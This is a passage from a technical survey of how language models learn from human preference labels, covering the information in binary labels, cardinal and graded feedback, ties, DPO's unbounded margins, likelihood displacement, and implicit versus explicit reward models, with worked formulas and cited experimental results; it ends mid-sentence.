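Information theory measures information in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand, so a perfectly reliable binary label carries at most 1 bit. Labels from people carry less, because people make mistakes and disagree. If a label is right with probability $p$, whichever response is better, the most it can carry is

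$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A binary label carries at most 0.53 bits of information if it is right 90% of the time, 0.19 bits if it is right 75% of the time, and none if it is right half the time.

If a 200-token response contains one faulty token, equally likely to be at any position, locating it takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. At 0.19 bit per label, that requires at least 40 or so labels for a single response.

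Even 40 is optimistic, because it assumes that every comparison is as informative as possible. To make comparisons that informative, a tester could show labellers the original response beside a copy with any fault in the first 100 tokens corrected, then keep halving the part that contains the fault. With perfect labels, eight such comparisons would be enough to find the fault, since $2^8 = 256$. Preference datasets don't contain comparisons like these, and the two responses usually differ in many places at once.

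The shortfall is proportionally as large for a whole dataset. The summarisation data behind the job-offer test contained 64,832 comparisons, which carry about 12,000 bits at 0.19 bit each. Without any other information, locating one fault in each of 64,832 responses of 200 tokens would require nearly 500,000 bits.

A good reply to this argument is that a pretrained model does not start out treating all 200 tokens as equally likely to be at fault. From its training text it has some grasp of which names, numbers and claims fit the prompt, and commas are rarely the problem. If it could narrow the search to five equally likely tokens, locating the fault would take 2.3 bits, or about 12 labels. If it put 90% of the probability on the right token and spread the rest evenly over the others, the remaining uncertainty would be 1.2 bits, or six or seven labels. The model may also generalise from one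 fault to others of the same kind, as people who hold the optimistic view expect.

Token credit may therefore still be learnable despite the count, but most of the knowledge about where faults lie must come from the model, with the labels supplying a small correction. That is a weakness when the model is wrong about where the faults are. If it treats an unusual but correct figure as a likely error, one or two noisy labels will not fix that.

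### A theorem about trade-offs between prompts

A binary label doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer or which parts of it led to the preference, and the first omission has received more formal study. Feedback is ordinal if it gives only an order ("A is better than B"), and cardinal if it also gives the size of the difference on a scale comparable across prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training algorithm limited to ordinal comparisons can always choose the best model available to it, however many comparisons it receives.

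The proof uses two models that behave identically except on two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the other. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers the first model, while another cares more about the second prompt and prefers the second model. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their labels are identical. An algorithm trained on those labels must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the model they like less. Collecting more labels does not help, because the two datasets remain identical at any size.

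In their illustration, Model A corrects a critical medical error in its answer to one of three prompts, an improvement worth 100 on their scale. Model B makes minor improvements to the other two answers, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, although Model A's gain is 250 times Model B's total gain.

The theorem matters only if training has to trade one prompt against another. If a model could give the best answer to every prompt, its training would not need to account for which prompts were more important. To see whether trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the DPO loss on 100 validation pairs. The average loss fell during training, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss than at the start. Trade-offs would produce this pattern, but so would a failure to generalize from the training pairs to some new ones.

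This result establishes that ordinal labels cannot show whether the medical answer matters more than the answers to the other two prompts. It has no bearing on which word in the medical answer was dangerous. A cardinal label of 100 would not identify that word either, because it would be a single number for the whole response.

Cardinal labels could still help indirectly with token credit. In the two-token language described earlier, many people had to label each of three pairs to reveal the reward gaps. An exact cardinal label states the gap, so one label per pair would be enough. For real responses, though, the labeled pairs would still cover only a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

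### Can repeated comparisons reveal strength?

Defenders of binary labels can answer that repeated comparisons already measure how strongly one response is preferred, since under the Bradley-Terry model the win rate for a pair determines the gap between the two responses' rewards. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes noiseless labels, so the better response wins 100% of the time, however small the gap.

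Whitfill and Slocum reply that how often people prefer a response is different from how much the preference matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over an otherwise identical one that has it, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. They add that real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair, and a single label isn't enough to estimate a win rate.

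They also cite the distribution of cardinal judgements in their own data, which is more sharply peaked than the logistic curve they say the Bradley-Terry model implies. This is weaker evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise around the reward gap of one pair and doesn't specify how gaps vary from one pair to the next.

A more technical version of the objection comes from Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They allow the noise in people's choices to vary between prompts, since some questions are vaguer than others. The probability of preferring one response then becomes

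$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $q(x)$ is the noise for that prompt. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 gives a 73% win rate, and so does a gap of 10 with noise of 10. Unlimited binary labels cannot distinguish these cases. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids the ambiguity only by assuming that the noise is the same everywhere.

The unknown noise scale does less damage to token credit. The scale is the same for every response to a given prompt, so repeated comparisons would still show that one gap was twice as large as another on that prompt. They could not show how a gap on one prompt compares with a gap on a different prompt, which the medical example requires.

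### Asking what a better answer is worth

To collect cardinal feedback, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from experimental economics. They asked labellers for the most they would hypothetically pay to receive the better response instead of the worse one. In money, 5 is worth five times as much as 1, which is not true of a rating out of five. Five labellers gave over 25,000 of these judgements on pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Part of their dataset measures value in multiples of a reference improvement instead of money.

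The labellers reported anecdotally that naming a price took 6 to 10% longer than making a binary choice. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed about 67% of the time. If agreement means picking the same response, labellers who are each independently right about 79% of the time would agree that often, so the 75% in the information count is realistic.

For training, they replaced DPO's loss with a squared error. If $\Delta$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards and $w$ is the stated price after rescaling, the loss of cardinal DPO is

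$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = (\Delta - w)^2$$

Cardinal DPO trains the model to separate two responses more widely when the pair has a higher price, and hardly at all when the price is near zero. On held-out pairs, its squared error in predicting the prices people gave was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. Prices therefore contain a learnable signal that binary labels did not supply. The size of the improvement is less informative, because only the cardinal model was trained on prices, and the test measured how well each model predicted them.

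Three experiments compared the methods. The first, which is the most direct test of the theorem, involved no language-model training. Labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for them to judge each model as a whole. Each method then used the prompt-level labels to give more weight to one of the models. In 401 such cases, cardinal DPO favoured the model that the labeller preferred 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%, a statistically significant difference. In the 48 cases where the methods favoured different models, cardinal DPO matched the labeller's preference 91.7% of the time.

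The second experiment trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on preferences simulated by a reward model. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. But the reward model supplied exact reward gaps as labels, without the noise in human prices.

The third experiment trained the same model on the human judgements. Every row of the table except the last shows how often each trained model's implicit reward ranked a held-out pair the way the labeller did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

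| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, cardinal training did no better than DPO on pairs in general, but it did somewhat better on important ones and worse on style. However, both models ranked pairs little better than a coin flip, and results varied greatly with $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, accuracy was 50% for DPO and 65% for cardinal DPO, while at $\beta = 0.25$ both fell to 34%. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, which test knowledge and truthfulness, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

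*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of preferences without asking annotators for it, using by-products of labelling such as how long a person took to choose. Quick decisions often indicate strong preferences, but some people decide everything quickly, so the method compares times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator. It ranks those choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. In simulations with known rewards, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed this benefit, which shows that it came from the timing information.

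Knowing how strongly people prefer one answer to another can help rank answers that nobody compared directly. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C. The binary labels "A beats C" and "A beats B" don't show whether B or C is better.

### Graded labels

A short scale is a cheaper compromise between a binary choice and a price. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public preference datasets, grade each pair on seven levels, from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Training methods often discard these grades or insert them into the binary loss by rule of thumb.

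Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead apply ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Let $\Delta$ now be the reward gap according to an explicit reward model. The method divides the number line into seven intervals, one per grade, separated by thresholds $\zeta$ that it learns along with the rewards. For a positive grade $k$, the probability and the loss are

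$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log P(k)$$

with $\zeta_4$ set to infinity, so that the top grade has no upper limit.

Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the negative ones mirror them, and an annotator chooses the middle grade, "better". If the reward gap is 2, the model gives that grade a probability of 35%, and the loss is 1.04. If the gap is 5, the probability drops to 9% and the loss rises to 2.41, because an annotator who saw such a large difference would probably have chosen "significantly better". But the binary loss is always lower at 5 than at 2.

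If every pair already falls in the right interval, scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor keeps lowering the loss. The team therefore penalises large thresholds.

The comparison with binary training used Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the ordinal model made 282 errors and the binary model 433. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the binary model. The drop in errors is the more reliable finding, because penalising the thresholds keeps all of the ordinal model's rewards on a smaller scale, which would make its mistakes look smaller in any case.

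Results against other ways of using the grades were mixed. Across three base models and two datasets, the best ordinal variant had the highest RewardBench average in three of six cases. It predicted grades only moderately well, giving the exact grade for 29.7% of 448 test pairs and coming within one level for 72.5%. The older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

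Shifting every training label by one level hardly changed the RewardBench average, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.85. The team explains that the learned thresholds absorb the shift, and suggests that this benchmark does not depend much on getting the grades exactly right.

### Margins and soft targets

The older methods that Afsharrad and colleagues tested each change the binary loss in a different way. Meta's Llama 2 subtracts an amount $m$, fixed for each grade, from the reward gap, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The HelpSteer2 developers multiply the loss by the grade. Apple's developers treat the grade as a probability $p$ that the preferred response is really better, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest. The table adds a column for the reward gap that minimizes each loss.

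| Method | Loss for one pair | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ | none, larger is always better |
| Subtracted margin | $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$ | none |
| Scaled loss | $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$ | none |
| Soft label | $-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$ | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Ordinal regression | $-\log P(k)$ | midway between two thresholds, none for the top grade |
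| Cardinal DPO | $(\Delta - w)^2$ | $w$ |

Subtracting a margin or scaling the loss gives strong preferences more effect on training, but widening the gap still lowers the loss for every pair. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, which is 1.10 for $p = 0.75$ and 2.94 for $p = 0.95$.

All of these losses can be used with DPO if $\Delta$ is the difference between implicit rewards, although Afsharrad's team derived the DPO version of ordinal regression without testing it. None of them changes how a pair's update is divided within a response. The shared multiplier may depend on the grade, so a severe dosing error would produce a bigger update for both the dose and the punctuation after it.

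Kim, Seo and colleagues tested soft labels in DPO directly in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024). They set the target probability to $\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two responses' quality scores and $\gamma$ is a constant they tuned. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a one-point difference gives a target of 62% and a six-point difference gives 95%. The scores came from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses, and from users' votes on Reddit answers in the SHP dataset. They evaluated the models on MT-bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10.

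| Model and data | DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.49 | 7.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 7.41 | 7.58 |

The gains were largest on the noisy Reddit data, where ordinary DPO left the 7B model below its starting score of 6.84. The smaller model gained almost nothing from the graded UltraFeedback labels on this test, though its RewardBench score rose from 59.4 to 62.3. At 7B, margin matching also cut the calibration error from 0.198 to 0.097. This error is the gap between the model's confidence in its rankings and how often they are right.

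Kim's team tested whether any softening of the targets would work as well by lowering the target by the same amount for every pair. The 7B score on UltraFeedback fell to 7.12, below ordinary DPO. Dropping pairs with small differences raised the SHP score to as much as 7.08 but lowered the UltraFeedback score to about 7. Weak preferences evidently contain useful information, at least when the ratings are fairly clean.

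The newest of these methods combines margins with an estimate of how noisy each prompt is. Khorasani and colleagues subtract a margin based on the annotator's grade from the reward gap and divide the result by a learned noise scale:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta - \tau m}{q(x)}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the size of the margins. Most prompts have only one labelled pair, which is too little to estimate $q(x)$ separately for each prompt, so the team trains a small network to predict $q(x)$ from features of the prompt, using reward gaps from auxiliary models that did not train on that prompt. They acknowledge that the predictions may reflect those models' errors as well as disagreement between people.

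Their best version also divides each response's log-ratio by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a separate reward model preferred its responses to DPO's in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3% on another. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, it won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo's answers after a correction for length, compared with 16.4% for DPO. Because this version changes the margins, the noise scale and the treatment of length together, the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from knowing the strength of preferences.

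### Ties

A binary label is most misleading when neither response is better. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. Such responses can both be good or both be bad, and the paper's method uses GPT-4's scores to treat the two cases differently. If both are good, it trains the model towards one of them without penalising the other. If both are bad, it only makes the rejected response less likely.

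Developers often discard close pairs instead, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found support for this practice in ordinary DPO. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for translation and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for summarisation. Adding close pairs, each labelled with a nominal winner, worsened results on both tasks.

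They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older extensions that allow for ties. In the first, by Rao and Kupper, a judge declares a winner only if the difference seems large enough:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta - \alpha) - \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that matches the label. Chen's team set $\alpha$ to 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. Training on a pair with a winner raises the reward gap, while training on a tie moves it towards zero. The second extension, by Davidson, has a similar effect and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

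With either extension, the tied pairs no longer did any harm, and the models performed about as well as DPO trained on clear preferences alone while staying closer to the reference model. They were also better at recognising ties. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards from ordinary DPO correctly identified 87% of clear preferences in held-out translations but 33% of ties under the Rao-Kupper rule. The version trained with that rule identified 75% of clear preferences and 72% of ties. Ordinary DPO gave many tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1, even though an automatic metric had scored the two translations almost equally.

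These ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles people who cannot decide. But ties could be particularly useful for token credit. In the two-token language, if a model wrongly put all the credit on the first token, one reliable tie label on "ab" against "ba" would expose the mistake. With binary labels, it would take many comparisons of the two to show that each wins half the time.

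## The case that the fault lies in the objective, not the label

Some critics of DPO accept the labels and blame the way DPO learns from them. Their evidence is that other methods, given the same labels, sometimes judge or write responses better. They identify four problems. The DPO loss rewards ever-larger margins, it can make chosen responses less likely, the implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording, and a model with limited parameters cannot express every reward. (Others object to the equal multiplier on every token and reweight the tokens instead.)

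These problems concern whole responses, but they also affect token credit, because if a response's total implicit reward is wrong, some of its token scores must be wrong too.

### Margins without a limit

The DPO loss for a pair is 0.127 when the margin is 2, 0.0067 when it is 5 and 0.000045 when it is 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. Disagreement between labellers would limit the margin, but with one label per pair, the observed win rate is 100%, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite reward gap.

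Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyze the loss in a simplified setting where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum as the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero, as long as the chosen responses' probabilities stay above zero. A model could therefore nearly minimize the loss while giving almost all its probability to text that appears nowhere in the data.

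A larger value of the constant $\beta$ slows the drift but does not change its end point. To reach a margin of 5, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow about 150-fold if $\beta$ is 1, and by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ if $\beta$ is 0.1.

Real models share parameters across responses, and developers usually stop training after one or two passes through the data. But Fisch's team argue that their setting is closer to practice than it looks, because datasets often have one label per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. Stopping early is also a compromise, since the right time to stop for one pair may be too late for another.

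An obvious remedy is to give the score gap in every pair the same finite target, which Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a rival to DPO, does with a squared error. However, a fixed target can shrink the gap between two responses when the data gain a comparison that favors the higher-scoring one. Suppose the target is 1 and the data show that B beats A and C beats B. IPO scores B 1 above A and C 1 above B, so C is 2 above A. If the data also show that C beats A, IPO pushes that gap toward 1 as well, and the best compromise puts C only 1.33 above A, even though the extra comparison should have strengthened the case for C.

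Fisch and colleagues instead take the target for each pair from an explicit reward model $r$. In the notation used for DPO, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \Big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \big[\beta\, \rho_\theta(y_1) - \beta\, \rho_\theta(y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

This is the loss of cardinal DPO, with the gap between a reward model's scores replacing a labeller's price. If the reward model scores one response 1.5 above the other, the loss is lowest when the margin is 1.5. The team calls the method reward model distillation and proves that if $r$ is the true reward and the pairs cover every possible response, the loss has the same solution as RLHF. The pairs themselves need no labels, and the reward model can be larger than the model being trained.

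The reward model learns from the same binary labels, and its loss also has no finite minimum, but its gaps can still be better because developers can restrain a separate reward model in ways that are hard to apply to DPO. They can stop its training early, penalise extreme scores or combine several reward models. Even without these measures, its score for any response is finite.

The team tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabelled every pair with it, so they had a known reward to measure against. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. The oracle tended to favour longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading.

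When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The best version in these cases used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different bias about length. At each step, the model matched whichever of the five was closest to its own implicit reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This required knowing that length was the problem. An ensemble built from checkpoints of a single reward model produced no gain.

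Without an artificial bias, distillation helped much less. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, DPO beat the starting model in 64.2% of comparisons, distillation from one reward model in 65.6% and distillation from the ensemble in 65.8%. Against each other, DPO and single-model distillation each won 48.2% of the time. Distillation seems most useful when the preference data are skewed in a way developers can anticipate.

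### When chosen responses become less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.23, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. Other responses now have 94.5% of the probability instead of 80%, although this pair provides no evidence that any of them is good.

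Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q* that some decline is to be expected. Averaged over responses that the reference model writes, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\beta\, \rho_\theta(y)\big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

The right-hand side is negative as soon as training changes the model. For example, if the reference model splits its probability equally between two responses and the trained model splits it 80 to 20, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of its output. The average implicit reward of the chosen responses should then fall too.

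In the team's summarisation runs, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell after this kind of fine-tuning. Without it, their average showed little trend, and the rewards of chosen responses stayed above zero. A falling probability is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. A model that improves on its reference must take probability from typical responses, and whether it improves depends on which responses gain that probability.

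Fisch and colleagues describe a case in which DPO makes the wrong responses more likely. They prove that when a model ignores word order and picks each word independently, DPO moves probability towards responses that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. Suppose the vocabulary has six words, the chosen response is "the safe dose is low" and the rejected one is "the safe dose is high". At first, every five-word sequence has a probability of 0.013%. Once training has raised the logit of "low" by 4 and lowered that of "high" by 4, "low low low low low" has a probability of 70%. The chosen response has dropped to 0.000008%, even though its margin over the rejected one has grown throughout.

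Real language models take context into account, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports striking failures in them too. It uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the probability of chosen responses. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used one-token answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

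| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
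| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to harmless variants such as "yes" with a space before it. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. The team saw similar results in models without the initial fine-tuning, so the explanation from *From r to Q* cannot fully account for them.

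The proposed cause is geometric. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and stores another vector for every token. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the logit of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, but "Never" is a stronger version of "No" here, so moving away from it also moves the hidden vector towards "Yes". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the logit of "No" back up, so whether it rises or falls overall depends on which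 effect is stronger.

### Which pairs do the damage

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors at every position in the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

The name stands for centered hidden embedding similarity, and a high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the score, the team sorted preference data by it and trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses became more probable in the lowest-scoring groups, but their probability fell further as a group's score increased. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

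This matters for token credit because a pair that differs in only one important word is especially informative about that word. But if the model represents the two versions similarly, training on the pair may also lower the probability of the correct version. The result for edits suggests that shared wording alone is not enough to cause this.

In one experiment, the team tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, and an automatic judge ranked refusals above compliance. The models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For those prompts, a separate reward model chose the preferred response. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop on held-out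 prompts was similar.

Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better and increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% did the same, but keeping more than that made refusals fall again.

The better remedy changes the data and keeps the same objective, which complicates the case against DPO. Most of these labels recorded a preference between two refusals, and that choice matters little for safety. An option to mark such pairs as ties might have avoided some of the harm. Razin's team also notes that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, where displacement may often be benign.

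### Implicit and explicit reward models

DPO and an explicit reward model can share the same starting model, labels and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. DPO adds up token log-ratios. The explicit model multiplies a learned vector by the hidden vector at the end of the response, which summarises the whole text. If the explicit model ranks new responses better, the difference cannot come from the labels.

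Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on unseen pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the training dataset's unseen pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

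The implicit reward did better in some cases. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Chatbot Arena, it was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, against 56.3% for the explicit model.

Lin's team then used each kind of reward to label fresh responses for further rounds of DPO. Both versions started from the same DPO model, which won 10.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

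One explanation for the gap is that DPO trains a model to produce good responses as well as recognise them, and producing them is often harder. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route can be very hard, even though checking a proposed one is easy.

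The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward model did so 98.0% of the time. Yet the DPO model could not write any valid routes, even for networks it had trained on. This is consistent with the theory, because a margin requires only a relative change in probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, correct responses can have a margin of 1 over incorrect ones even if they are no more than about 22,000 times as likely as before training. If their probability began at one in a trillion, they would still almost never appear.

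### Why exact wording matters

The team's own explanation comes from following one training step and asking how it changes the reward of a response $\bar y$ that is not in the training pair. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the hidden vectors $h$ fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar y) \approx \eta\, c\; h(\bar y) \cdot \big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the weight from the DPO gradient. The reward rises if the hidden vector of $\bar y$ is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Hidden vectors tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain as well.

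For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $\bar y$ and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the hidden vectors at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient. Contributions from the chosen response count positively and those from the rejected response negatively. For tokens $a$ and $b$, the coefficient is

$$\kappa(a, b) = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\, p_b(v)$$

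where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's probabilities for the next token at the positions of $a$ and $b$. The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and that is where exact wording comes in.

Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and the only training pair prefers "good" to "awful". The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Probability | Coefficient with "good" | Coefficient with "awful" | Net effect |
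|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| great | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| awful | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| terrible | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The implicit rewards of "great" and "terrible" fall by the same amount, so the model has learned nothing about which is better. An explicit reward model would favour "great" if the hidden vector for "great" were closer to the one for "good" than the vector for "terrible" is. Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed hidden vectors and one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%.

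Real training changes the hidden vectors too, so the team checked the prediction in full models. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit rewards favor reworded disagreement.

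This is a serious problem for the optimistic view of token credit, which relies on generalisation. If DPO training generalises poorly from a word to its synonym, it is less likely to generalise from one invented fact to another.

A broader comparison had more mixed results. It used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the rewording tests used responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For those trained on RewardMATH, the rewording test used a different set of mathematics solutions, and the new subjects were general chat and code.

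| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

As the theory predicts, the explicit models generalized better to new wording. But after training on UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards were almost 10 points more accurate than the explicit models on new subjects, and the team leaves the reason to future work. The size of the gap on familiar data is uncertain because it was over 10 points on UltraFeedback here but never exceeded 3 in Lin's experiments.

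The team also ruled out two simpler explanations. Explicit models that used the hidden vectors of every token, instead of only the last, kept their advantage. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap either.

### Rewards a model cannot express

The proof that DPO can represent any reward assumes that the model can give every response any probability. Real models have far more possible responses than parameters, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what DPO does when no setting of the parameters matches the true reward, which statisticians call misspecification.

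They prove that, with unlimited labels, DPO finds the expressible reward that minimises

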